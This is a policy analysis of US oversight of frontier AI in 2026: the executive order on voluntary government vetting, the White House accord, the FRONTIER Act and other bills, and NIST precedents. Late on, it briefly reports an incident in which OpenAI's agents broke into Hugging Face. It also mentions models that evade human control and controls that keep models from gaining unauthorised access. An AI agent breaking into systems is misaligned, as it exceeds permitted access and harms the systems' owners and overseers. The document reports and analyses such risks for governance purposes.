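| Set up a clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury, consulting the National Cyber Director, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | None stated |
| Develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability | Treasury, the NSA and CISA | Consulted, through the Commerce Department |
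| Decide which models are "covered frontier models" | The director of the NSA | None stated |
| Design the voluntary framework with developers | Treasury, the NSA and CISA | Consulted, through the Commerce Department |

The order never mentions the centre. It requires the agencies building the classified benchmark only to consult NIST, although Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* listed NIST as one of the builders. Even the consulting role was a late addition, since BGR found that the May draft had left the commerce secretary out of that part of the process. The order doesn't require the agencies to have the centre run tests, but they could ask it to, and its May agreements with developers provide for classified work.

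A model is covered because of its "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that gave dangerous help with biology but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered, although the centre's mission includes biosecurity.

The order's 30 days count back from the date a developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", the selected organisations that get it early to repair their systems. Several news reports, including Prairie Public's, wrongly described them as days before public release. If a developer planned to give a model to banks and software companies on 1 October and to the public on 1 November, the government's access could begin on 1 September, two months before the public's.

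Participation is voluntary. The order states that the section authorises no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", and it sets no penalty for a developer that stays out. Tom's Hardware cited reports that an early, unsigned draft would have made the vetting mandatory, but the public text of the signed order rules that out.

It is less clear whether a developer can comfortably refuse to take part. *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026), a legal analysis published by Mondaq, concluded that the order seems intended to use voluntary participation to achieve much the same result as compulsory approval. It also noted that officials help choose the trusted partners but that the order gives no criteria for choosing them.

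Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned in comments reported by Tom's Hardware that officials could use this role against companies in conflict with the administration. He had some grounds for concern, because the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, which barred defence contractors from using its technology. Anthropic's lawsuit over the label was still unresolved in June. Anthropic nonetheless called the order an important step, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. OpenAI also welcomed the order and asked for mandatory testing by the centre.

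### A framework that outsiders cannot read

The agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to design the framework. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that it was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that the companies at a White House meeting on 4 August agreed to the arrangement. They included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to Forlini's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

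The benchmarks and thresholds are classified. The Next Web reported that the framework is unclassified but that the administration had no plans to publish it. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that it was still unpublished on 10 September.

There is a reasonable case for keeping the benchmark secret. A developer that knew the questions could train a model to fail them, and foreign governments might learn from a published threshold what the NSA considers dangerous. It is much harder to see why the administration would withhold an unclassified description of how a company applies, who sees its model and how officials choose trusted partners. A small developer that wasn't at the meeting has no obvious way to tell whether its next model might be covered, or what it would be agreeing to by taking part.

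Secrecy also limits the framework's legal effect. Because the AI RMF is public, a state can write it into a statute and a jury can compare a company's conduct with it. Neither can easily use a document that only the government and a few companies have seen. The order gives NIST a right to be consulted, but any larger role for the centre would also be in a text that the public cannot check.

### Export controls, GPT-5.6 and Gold Eagle

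The promise of no licensing covers only the section on frontier models, and a later section preserves the powers that agencies already have by law. Those powers include export controls. The Commerce Department, which includes NIST, can require a licence before a company sends certain technology abroad, and breaking the rules can be a crime.

In the summer of 2026, the federal government used an export-control directive to take Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market, then later lifted it. This was the clearest example that year of the government stopping the sale of an AI model, and the binding force came from export-control law. The centre can test a model and pass its findings to officials who have export-control powers, but NIST has no authority to issue or lift such a directive.

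OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had a restricted release that summer. Outsiders may not be able to tell whether a developer restricted a release by choice, at an official's request or because it was ordered to. The June order provides for the second case, in which a developer shows the government a model and then consults officials about who else should have early access. The developer is cooperating, perhaps under pressure, but a poor test result has not legally bound it to do anything.

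The Gold Eagle AI cybersecurity clearinghouse deals with the software flaws that such models find. Under the order's plan, companies and agencies use it to coordinate their searches for flaws, confirm which ones are real, and decide which to fix first. This is useful because two models may report the same flaw to a software company that has time to fix only a few. The order put the Treasury in charge and made industry's participation voluntary. The clearinghouse can help distribute a patch, but nothing in the order allows it to make a company install one.

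### What the September accord asks of developers

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX AI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is one page long and voluntary. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four layers of controls and audits:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and use for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and prevent them from hacking or gaining access they should not have
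- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and fixes any problems
- independent external auditing
- oversight by the company's board

*Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (Sanger, 2026) reports that the companies also agreed to place outside experts inside their development process, with the power to raise the alarm. This commitment goes further than the voluntary pledges many of the same companies made to President Biden in 2023.

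Companies are mostly responsible for the checking themselves. The four layers consist of a company's staff, its auditor and its directors. None of them work for the government or a competitor, although the president said the companies were "really going to be policing each other". The layers do not include the centre, which Sanger called "a bit player" in the current debates.

The embedded experts are the most promising part, but much depends on who chooses them. Sanger traces the idea to the inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency sends to nuclear sites. Those inspectors work for the agency, which can report a country to the United Nations Security Council. An expert the developer selects, pays and can dismiss would find it harder to report bad news, even with a written right to report it.

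Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 pledges, told Sanger that the Biden White House knew they would not be enough and followed them with an executive order. He thought the government would have to act again. Buchanan has since consulted for Anthropic, which signed both sets of promises, but he is right that the order followed the pledges.

A company that broke the accord could still get into legal trouble indirectly. The Federal Trade Commission can act against businesses that deceive consumers, so it could pursue a developer that advertised independent audits but never had them done. A developer that accurately described weak audits would probably be safe.

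On 4 October the president announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and report within 120 days on the technology's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring. The report is therefore due at about the beginning of February 2027. It could recommend a way to check the accord, but a recommendation would not bind the companies either.

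## What would the bills in Congress write into law?

Five proposals in Congress in 2026 would change the centre's legal status or the duties of the companies whose models it tests. Two would write the centre into law and keep its testing voluntary. The other three would require developers of frontier models to accept outside checks, either from licensed private organisations or from the National Security Agency (NSA). None had become law by 4 December 2026, and any that Congress has not passed by the end of its term on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

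### The bills that would keep testing voluntary

The oldest of the five bills is the Future of AI Innovation Act, led by Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell. The Senate Commerce Committee approved a version by voice vote in 2024, according to MeriTalk, but that Congress ended without passing it. The senators introduced a new version on 26 February 2026. *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (Office of Senator Todd Young, 2026) says the new version reflects President Trump's AI Action Plan and the "pro-innovation rebranding" of AISI as CAISI.

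The 2026 version would formally establish the centre at NIST, where it would develop voluntary standards, benchmarks and evaluations with companies and other agencies. It would also create prize competitions, and testbeds with the national laboratories. MeriTalk reports that NIST would have to develop standards for watermarking and for detecting AI-generated content, a subject the Commerce Department left out of the centre's task list in 2025.

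The bill would also expand the government's power to hire technical experts, and would require oversight and audits of "temporary fellows", outsiders who work at an agency for a limited time. Fellowships quickly bring in scarce expertise, but a fellow may expect to return to an employer with a stake in the agency's decisions. An audit can catch such a conflict of interest, though usually only after the fellow has done the work.

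The closest equivalent in the House is the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte sponsored and the House Science Committee advanced in June. Its text of 16 June, from just before the committee vote, would create a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" inside NIST, keeping the initials CAISI. The director would have to set up a process for voluntary agreements with developers and evaluation organisations, and evaluate American and foreign models for risks such as hacking and chemical or biological weapons. The director would also support NIST's laboratories in writing voluntary standards. The bill rules out any regulatory or enforcement power.

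Several of its clauses would shape the centre's daily work:

- The commerce secretary would appoint the director within three months, acting through the under secretary who runs NIST. The director must have suitable experience, but needs no Senate confirmation.
- The centre could hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal civil service rules, at up to the vice president's salary. The cap does not apply to ordinary staff.
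- The director "may" publish an evaluation but does not have to.
- Before publishing any standard or guideline, the director must consult AI developers. The bill does not require a public comment period.
- The director would have a place in any White House process on AI policy between agencies, and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council.

Under the House bill, the secretary would report each year on gaps in the centre's staff and recommend ways to fill them, including fellowships and temporary assignments from outside the government. The bill does not mention audits of fellows, although senators want checks on people in these arrangements.

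The confidentiality clause may be the most important. The centre could not publish information that a developer gave it without the developer's consent, and no federal, state or local government could use that information "to regulate an activity" of the developer related to the information. This would encourage developers to be frank with the centre. But it is unclear from the text whether a test result counts as the developer's information or the centre's own. If it is the developer's, the developer could block its publication, and officials might be unable to act on it even if it revealed a serious danger.

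The bill also allows, but does not require, the secretary to study moving the centre to another part of the Commerce Department or making it a separate agency within the department. If the secretary does the study, the results must go to the House and Senate committees within 30 days. Only Congress could then change where the law places the centre.

### The draft that became separate bills

Obernolte had already released a much larger proposal on 4 June with Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their 269-page discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), would give the centre 27 duties, compared with eight in the Science Committee's bill. They range from evaluating foreign models to listing the occupations for which the country most needs AI training. The commerce secretary would set up the centre and appoint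 its director, and the draft does not place it inside NIST.

The draft would also make the centre something close to a regulator. The centre would license "independent verification organisations", private bodies that audit the largest developers. It would read their reports, refer violations to the attorney general and withdraw licences from bad auditors.

The drafters then split their text into 11 bills so that each could go to the committee responsible for its subject, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). A single bill might have had to go through as many as eight committees. The safety rules went into the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced on 23 July. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, 2026) called it part of the broader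 framework.

The FRONTIER Act gives the licensing job to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security and does not mention NIST or the centre. If Congress passed only this bill, the centre would still depend on executive direction, and a much more powerful office would open elsewhere in the same department.

| | AI Security and Innovation Act | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
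| **Main body** | The centre, in NIST | The centre, under the commerce secretary | Under secretary for AI security |
| **Who appoints its head** | Commerce secretary, through NIST's under secretary | Commerce secretary | Commerce secretary |
| **Government testing** | Voluntary | Voluntary | No routine testing |
| **Outside audits** | None | Twice a year for large developers | Yearly for large developers, plus an assessment at least every six months for very large ones |
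| **Experts on special pay** | Up to 15 | No cap | No provision |
| **Publication** | Director may publish evaluations | Centre publishes combined audit findings | Developers publish redacted audit reports |
| **Money** | $20 million a year, 2027–2032 | $100 million a year, 2027–2029, plus fees | No sum authorised; fees cover registration |
| **Expiry** | Five years | Three years | None |

The clauses that create these posts add no conflict-of-interest rules for the person appointed, who would be subject only to general federal ethics law. The draft and the FRONTIER Act set much stricter rules for the private verifiers, although the official who licenses the verifiers would have more influence than any one of them.

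The split could cause a problem if Congress passed both the Science Committee's bill and the FRONTIER Act. Suppose a developer voluntarily gives the centre a model, and the centre finds that the model can shut down power stations. The commerce secretary, who oversees both offices, would want to use that finding to restrict the model. The developer could object that the confidentiality clause forbids this use. A court might reject that objection, since the centre produced the finding itself, but Congress could avoid the dispute by adding an exception for emergencies.

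### How independent verification would work

The FRONTIER Act applies to developers that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It classifies them by their revenue and AI development spending over the previous 36 months. A "large" developer had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" developer had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion.

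The bill would require every large developer to publish a framework explaining how it handles catastrophic risk. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The definition covers models that help with weapons, models that carry out cyberattacks or commit serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade human control.

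The bill then requires two kinds of check. If a company promises in its framework to test each model's hacking ability for a week before release, an outside auditor would check once a year whether it had done so. A very large developer would also need a licensed verification organisation to judge whether a week of testing, together with the developer's safeguards, was good enough. The June draft had combined the two checks and applied them to any developer with annual revenue above $500 million.

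To get a licence, an organisation would submit a plan describing its benchmarks and methods, its staff's qualifications and any subcontractors. The under secretary would have to find the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry. The bill leaves the definition of independence largely to regulations, which must include rules on conflicts of interest and disclosure of funding. Those regulations would determine whether an organisation could qualify if, for example, a developer had given it free computing time or once employed its founder.

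The verifier would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems. It would send each report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes after seeing the final version. The developer would then have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the verifier would have another seven days to say whether the fixes were adequate.

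The bill defines adequacy by a cost-benefit test, which a model passes if its "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. If a verifier expected $40 billion of benefits and a 1% chance of a $1 trillion disaster, the expected loss would be $10 billion and the model would pass. At a 5% chance, the expected loss would be $50 billion and it would fail. Present evaluations cannot reliably distinguish a 1% chance from a 5% chance, so two competent verifiers could easily disagree. Unlike the AI RMF, which leaves each organisation to set its own risk tolerance, the bill sets one for everybody, based on quantities that nobody can yet measure well.

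The nonprofit Fathom (2026), which developed and promotes the verification model, argues that a law should not fix one testing method because the technology changes too fast. Competing verifiers could improve their methods, and the government could remove those whose work proved unreliable. This is a good reason to leave the methods out of the statute, but a weaker reason to let developers choose among the verifiers, because a company might prefer the most lenient licensed one.

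The threat of losing a licence is supposed to prevent this. The under secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected. The FRONTIER Act adds an exception, missing from the June draft, for a verifier whose warnings the developer ignored. The exception is fairer and gives verifiers a reason to put their warnings in writing.

The bill also protects verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. A victim could sue only for death or serious physical injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. Few organisations would take the work without some protection, because a single disaster could bankrupt them. But under this bill, a verifier that was only careless could lose its licence but would not owe damages. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, would report every year on whether there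 were enough verifiers and whether they were independent.

### What a developer with a new model would have to do

A hypothetical company finishes training a frontier model on 1 March. Over the past three years, the company has earned $9 billion and spent $20 billion on AI, so it is "very large" under the FRONTIER Act. The model is unusually good at finding flaws in software. In this example, each proposal has become law without the others, and all its deadlines have passed.

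| Proposal | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act | Nothing compulsory; it can use the centre's standards and tests | Nothing compulsory |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Nothing compulsory; it can sign an agreement and let the centre test the model | Nothing compulsory |
| Great American AI Act draft | Publish a risk framework, and a report on the model by release day | Audits twice a year; report serious incidents to the centre within 15 days |
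| FRONTIER Act | Register with the under secretary; publish a risk framework, and a report on the model by release day | Yearly audit; assessment at least every six months; report serious incidents to the under secretary within 72 hours |
| American AI Security Act | Give the NSA the model and wait for its review | New NSA review after a substantial modification |

Under the first two bills, the company could release the model on 2 March without telling anyone in government. The company might still invite the centre to test the model, as several developers do now, because a free expert assessment is useful and refusing one might look bad.

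Under the June draft and the FRONTIER Act, it could also release the model on 2 March if it had published its framework and prepared the model report. Neither requires a verifier's approval first. The verifier's last regular report might be five months old and cover a weaker model. If the verifier decided that the new model's abilities made that report's conclusions wrong, it would have seven days to send the government a supplementary report.

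The FRONTIER Act has a faster procedure for an imminent catastrophic risk. Say the verifier concludes that the company's safeguards are failing and criminals could soon use the model to shut down hospitals. The verifier must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary may then issue a provisional order suspending all or part of the model's use, including use inside the company, for up to 45 days. If there is time, the company must first get a chance to fix the problem.

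The company could ask for a hearing within ten days of receiving the order, and the secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it after making a new finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. Fathom, which supports the bill, wants the government to have more tools to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is close.

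The same section would give the government a clear power to stop a dangerous model, but it would also limit the president. No federal official could use any other authority to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. In June 2026 the government used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models. Under the FRONTIER Act, an export-control order based mainly on fear of an imminent catastrophe would be unenforceable. An order with a different basis, such as keeping ordinary military technology from a rival country, could still stand.

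Of the five bills, only the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would make the company wait. MeriTalk reported that developers would have to give the NSA their models, along with information about training, safety tests and release plans. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30, so the company in the example could expect an answer by 31 March, or 30 April at the latest.

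The company would then generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model. If the agency missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway. This protects developers from indefinite delay, but an overworked NSA could let a dangerous model through by default. The Commerce Department would write the regulations, but MeriTalk's account describes no role for the centre in the reviews. Gottheimer said that outside testers could help developers but lacked the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. That argument does not favour the NSA over the centre, which is part of the government and has agreements that already allow classified testing.

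The FRONTIER Act has a gap for developers with little revenue. Suppose a start-up has spent $3 billion on a frontier model but has no product and almost no revenue. It would not count as a "large" developer, because a company has to pass both financial thresholds to do so. If it used the model only internally, it would still have to report serious incidents, and the secretary could issue an emergency order against it, but the bill's other duties would not apply. It would not have to publish a framework, register or hire an auditor, even though its model might be more capable than those of its larger competitors.

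### Why $100 million became $20 million

The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for the centre, while the Science Committee's bill authorises $20 million. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*.

The $100 million and the $20 million are authorisations, which only cap what the appropriations committees can provide. Those committees can even fund something that no statute specifically authorises, as they have done with the centre. A higher authorisation still helps the centre's supporters, because they can cite it when they ask the appropriators for more money.

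The committee kept the $20 million limit, although the two Republicans most involved wanted more. Obernolte called his own bill's figure "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also supported an increase, but wanted to authorise the centre in a way that "does not undermine future progress on the bill". Obernolte withdrew the amendment, saying nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. He also withdrew an amendment to remove the cap of 15 on specially paid experts. The committee then approved the bill unanimously.

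Babin's remark suggests a political calculation that a cheaper bill was more likely to pass the House and that the committee could raise the amount later. Roll Call did not report that a House rule prevented the larger sum. The calculation was reasonable in June, but the bill had not reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena, so the committee had not had the chance to raise the amount.

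With $100 million a year, the centre would have slightly more than UK AISI's estimated $80–90 million. With $20 million, it would have about a quarter of UK AISI's budget, but twice what it gets now.

The June draft also let the centre charge fees to verifiers and large developers, up to the cost of its work, and spend the money without waiting for Congress to appropriate it. This would protect the centre from budget cuts, but developers would be paying for part of the body that oversees them. The centre would, however, set the fees by regulation, so it would not have to negotiate them with each company.

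### What would happen to state laws

The hardest argument over these bills is about preemption, the power of a federal law to override state laws. The June draft would bar states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States could still regulate how people use AI, and general laws, such as consumer protection laws, would still apply, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* explained.

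Trahan's office told Saxena that the draft would preempt a California law on disclosing training data and parts of another on watermarks. It would also replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. Representative Erin Houchin, a co-sponsor, argued that a "patchwork of fifty different state laws" would slow American companies without doing much for consumers. Civil society organisations, AI safety advocates and labour groups criticised the preemption, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026).

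Under the draft, the centre would have received the incident reports and audits that states could no longer demand for themselves. State attorneys general could still have opted in to receive copies, and could have sued developers that broke the federal rules. But if the centre had too few staff to read the reports, the public would have had less protection than under the state laws the draft would have replaced. The centre's statutory basis, the audits and the preemption would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

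The FRONTIER Act narrows the preemption to three subjects: transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers handle them, and incident reports. It has no expiry date. A state could still pass laws to protect children or set conditions for its own purchases of AI.

Both texts could leave a gap between state and federal requirements, because the preemption has no delayed start but developers would have up to a year to publish their frameworks. If the FRONTIER Act became law in December 2026, California might immediately lose the power to enforce its framework requirement, and the federal one would not apply until December 2027. The under secretary would have until June 2027 to write the regulations for licensed assessments, and very large developers would have a year from the first licence to hire a verifier, so the assessments might not become compulsory until the middle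 of 2028 or later.

The gap may be smaller than it looks, because the bill blocks only state laws that impose "new substantive obligations". California could argue that its law, SB 53, imposes nothing new because it predates the bill. But the clause also stops states from "enforcing" such laws, which suggests that Congress meant to cover existing ones. Courts would probably have to decide what "new" means.

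NIST's guidance would keep some indirect force either way. Like SB 53, the FRONTIER Act would require large developers to describe how they take account of outside guidance and to comply with the frameworks they publish. The bill refers to "widely-accepted" approaches and frameworks, which would presumably include the AI RMF and the centre's testing guides. A developer's promise to follow one of these would become enforceable under federal law, with penalties of up to $1 million a day.

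### Where the bills stood in December 2026

In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wanted a committee to take up the bill in September and add language on containing AI systems, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). He was responding to an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. By mid-September, Obernolte was instead hoping for a hearing in November, after which the separate bills might be combined for a floor vote in December.

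The House referred the FRONTIER Act to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The American AI Security Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Intelligence Committee less than two months before the end of the Congress, leaving them very little time to consider it.

The annual defence bill was the most plausible remaining route. Congress nearly always passes one, and it used the bill for fiscal 2021 to enact NIST's existing AI mandate. But *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI proposals members were trying to attach in late November concerned exports of advanced chips. None of the four bills it lists is among the five discussed here. Negotiators could still make a late addition, though there was no public sign of one by 1 December.

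If none of the bills passes, sponsors will have to reintroduce them in January, and the Science Committee's unanimous vote will not carry over. The Future of AI Innovation Act already lapsed once, after its committee approval in 2024. The centre does not depend on the bills, so it would not close if they lapsed.

Democrats will control the new Congress, having won at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate in November. Their leaders have promised a lot of oversight, including of chip exports and of how AI companies disclose safety incidents, but have not agreed on how to write AI laws. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, declined in October to rule out a special House committee on AI. Some incoming committee chairs have been lobbying against the idea because it would take work away from them.

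The FRONTIER Act has the clearest route into the new Congress. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not yet agreed to her changes. Her version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one, so California could keep any stricter rules. It would also expand incident reporting and add audits for companies whose AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

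The change on state laws would answer the critics' main objection, but it would remove much of what had attracted Republicans to the bill. Trahan will probably still need some Republican support. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, four more than the Democrats will have. President Trump, who signed an order against state AI laws in December 2025, could also veto whatever passes.

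The Senate bill may also do better than before. Cantwell is the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee and would normally become its chair, which would let her decide when the committee votes on her proposal for the centre. Gottheimer has said he wants to start the next Congress with national security and critical infrastructure, the subjects of his NSA bill.

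## Would a statute make the centre stronger, and should it stay in NIST?

A statute would make the centre harder to abolish. Supporters of a statute often hope that it would also bring money, a power to demand models from developers, and protection from political interference, but Congress would have to provide each of these separately. The AI Security and Innovation Act, the only bill on the centre that a committee approved in 2026, would provide little of any of the three.

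### What codifying would change

A commerce secretary can currently close the centre without asking Congress. MeriTalk reported that Representative Obernolte wanted to make its work on evaluations and standards permanent. His bill's wording is fairly strong on this point. In the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), drafted for the committee's vote, the secretary "shall establish" the centre in NIST, and the centre's director "shall" evaluate American and foreign models.

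A hostile secretary could comply with the bill and still severely weaken the centre. The bill sets no minimum number of staff or evaluations, so a centre with four employees that tested a couple of models a year might well satisfy it. The law would also expire after five years.

Even limited stability might help with hiring, because an engineer is more likely to leave a well-paid job for an office that will still exist in three years. Transformer makes this argument for the bill. It discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation that also funds a lot of AI safety work, so Transformer may be sympathetic to the centre.

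The centre's funding depends on the appropriations committees, which already fund it without a statute. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, told a House hearing in January 2026 that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop. Transformer's two sources said a House rule also stops a bill from authorising more than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, and that this kept the bill's figure at $20 million. That conflicts with Roll Call's report that Obernolte formally offered a larger figure before withdrawing it.

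The bill would also leave testing voluntary, so the centre still couldn't demand a model.

The House bill would need further provisions to protect the centre from interference. In 2026 the White House removed a director of the centre four days after he started. According to Transformer, the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments in June, and officials at the centre were later asked to report informally to a White House office. The bill would not clearly have prevented any of this. It gives the director no fixed term, does not limit the reasons for dismissal, and leaves publication optional. It would require the centre's reports to go through the same internal review as those of NIST's laboratories, but only as far as the director found this "practicable and appropriate". Such a review might discourage an official from rewriting a result.

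Congress could allow the director to be dismissed only for misconduct, but courts might not uphold that limit. In 2020 the Supreme Court struck down a similar protection for the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, though courts may allow more protection for a more junior official inside a department. A deadline for publishing unclassified results would be legally safer. It would make it harder for the director's superiors to withhold findings, though it wouldn't protect the director from dismissal.

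NIST's history shows how little a statute does to prevent political interference. In 1953 the agency, then called the National Bureau of Standards, had been a statutory body for 52 years. Its tests had shown that a battery additive called AD-X2 was useless, and the commerce secretary, Sinclair Weeks, forced out the director, Allen Astin. Scientists protested, Weeks reinstated him, and a committee of the National Academy of Sciences confirmed the tests. Astin got his job back because his colleagues supported him and outsiders could check the result. Outsiders would find it much harder to check a finding based on a private benchmark or classified information.

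A statute also can't make officials listen to the centre. Transformer reports that the centre seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government forced it off the market in June, but that the tests had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among the president's advisers. A statute doesn't seem necessary for influence, either. UK AISI, which also lacks regulatory powers, has no founding statute, yet it appears to have more influence than the centre. It works closely with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI.

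Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the Institute for Law and AI, has modest expectations of the House bill. He told Transformer that the centre could do something like its present work, "but maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more". He thinks interest in a stronger centre might jump after a frightening event. His institute favours "radical optionality", meaning policies that preserve flexibility while nobody knows how AI will develop. That is a decent reason to codify even a small centre, because in a crisis Congress could enlarge an existing staff much faster than it could create one.

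### Four precedents inside NIST

NIST has long experience of doing technical work that other people then make binding. Four cases show different ways of dividing the job:

| Case | What NIST does | Who can make the result binding |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Framework | Leads the writing of voluntary guidance | The president, for federal agencies; legislatures, regulators and contracts, for companies |
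| Federal information security standards | Develops the standards | The commerce secretary, for federal agencies |
| Voting-system guidelines | Helps to draft them | The Election Assistance Commission adopts them; states decide whether to require them |
| Building-failure investigations | Finds the cause and recommends changes | State and local governments, through building codes |

The Cybersecurity Framework is the closest parallel to the centre, because it also began with a presidential order. In February 2013 President Obama told NIST to lead development of a framework for protecting critical infrastructure, such as power grids. The Congressional Research Service noted that the order did not exempt companies from liability for sharing information, an exemption that would have required a change in the law. NIST published the framework a year later, and Congress passed the Cybersecurity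 Enhancement Act in December 2014.

The Act limits later administrations less than Security Magazine suggested when it wrote that the Act "cements" NIST's mission into law. In the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, the framework is on a list of things that the commerce secretary "may" do through NIST, along with selling reference materials. The word "shall" appears only in the rules for how NIST does the work. For example, NIST must consult industry and must not require anyone to use particular products. Under this Act, a later president could have let the framework lapse but could not have had NIST make it compulsory for companies.

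The Cybersecurity Framework did not lapse. President Trump ordered federal agencies to use it in 2017, and NIST published version 2.0 under President Biden in 2024. It probably survived more because companies and agencies found it useful than because of the 2014 Act. The House bill uses the word "shall", so it would protect the centre's existence better than the Act protected the framework.

Both the 2014 Act and the House bill forbid governments to regulate a company using information it gave NIST for the programme, but only the 2014 Act says that this does not change any existing duty to report to a regulator. Without that provision, a developer that had told the centre about an accident might argue that a state could no longer use the same facts against it. Congress could prevent this by adding the provision to the House bill.

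It is still hard to tell how much the framework has achieved. *Public Law 113–274* (2014) ordered a study of which industries had adopted the voluntary standards and why others had not. The Government Accountability Office later found that most of the agencies responsible for those industries had not worked out how to measure adoption. The House bill would at least have the centre's director assess whether AI companies are using its guidance and what is stopping those that aren't.

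Under a 2002 law that Congress updated in 2014, NIST develops information security standards for federal agencies, the commerce secretary issues them, and agency heads must follow them. The White House budget office oversees compliance, and each agency's inspector general or an outside auditor checks it every year. National security systems have separate rules.

This arrangement gives real force to NIST's technical work without making NIST the enforcer, but agencies do not always comply. In 2015 the federal Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people. Its inspector general had warned the previous year that several of its systems lacked a valid security authorisation. An AI law that required agencies to follow the centre's testing guidance would need the same kind of checking, and probably stronger consequences for agencies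 that ignored the guidance.

For voting machines, the Help America Vote Act of 2002 divided the work further. NIST's director chairs a committee that drafts guidelines, and NIST provides technical support. The Election Assistance Commission, a separate federal body, votes on whether to adopt them. The guidelines are voluntary at the federal level, but many states require some form of federal testing or certification. NIST also assesses the laboratories that test the machines and recommends them to the commission, which accredits them.

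This keeps a measurement agency out of election politics, but the agency's work then depends on a body that may not function. From the end of 2010 until the end of 2014, the commission had too few members to vote. It took until 2015 to adopt a set of revisions that had been out for public comment in 2009. If Congress had the centre write tests for frontier models and another office approve the tests, a vacancy at that office could leave developers using tests written for models several generations old.

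The fourth case, building failures, is the one where NIST itself can compel cooperation. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, policymakers realised that no federal agency was mainly responsible for investigating why buildings collapse, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Surfside Building Collapse* (2021). Congress responded with the National Construction Safety Team Act of 2002. Under the U.S. Code, a NIST team may enter the site, inspect records, and take away materials for testing. The director can subpoena witnesses and evidence. If someone disobeys, the attorney general can ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena, and the court can punish continued refusal as contempt.

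After an investigation, NIST can only make recommendations. Under 15 U.S.C. § 7312, it has no authority to "require the adoption of building standards, codes, or practices". In the electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), NIST describes its recommendations as "one of many factors" that private code-writing bodies consider. State and local governments then decide which codes to adopt.

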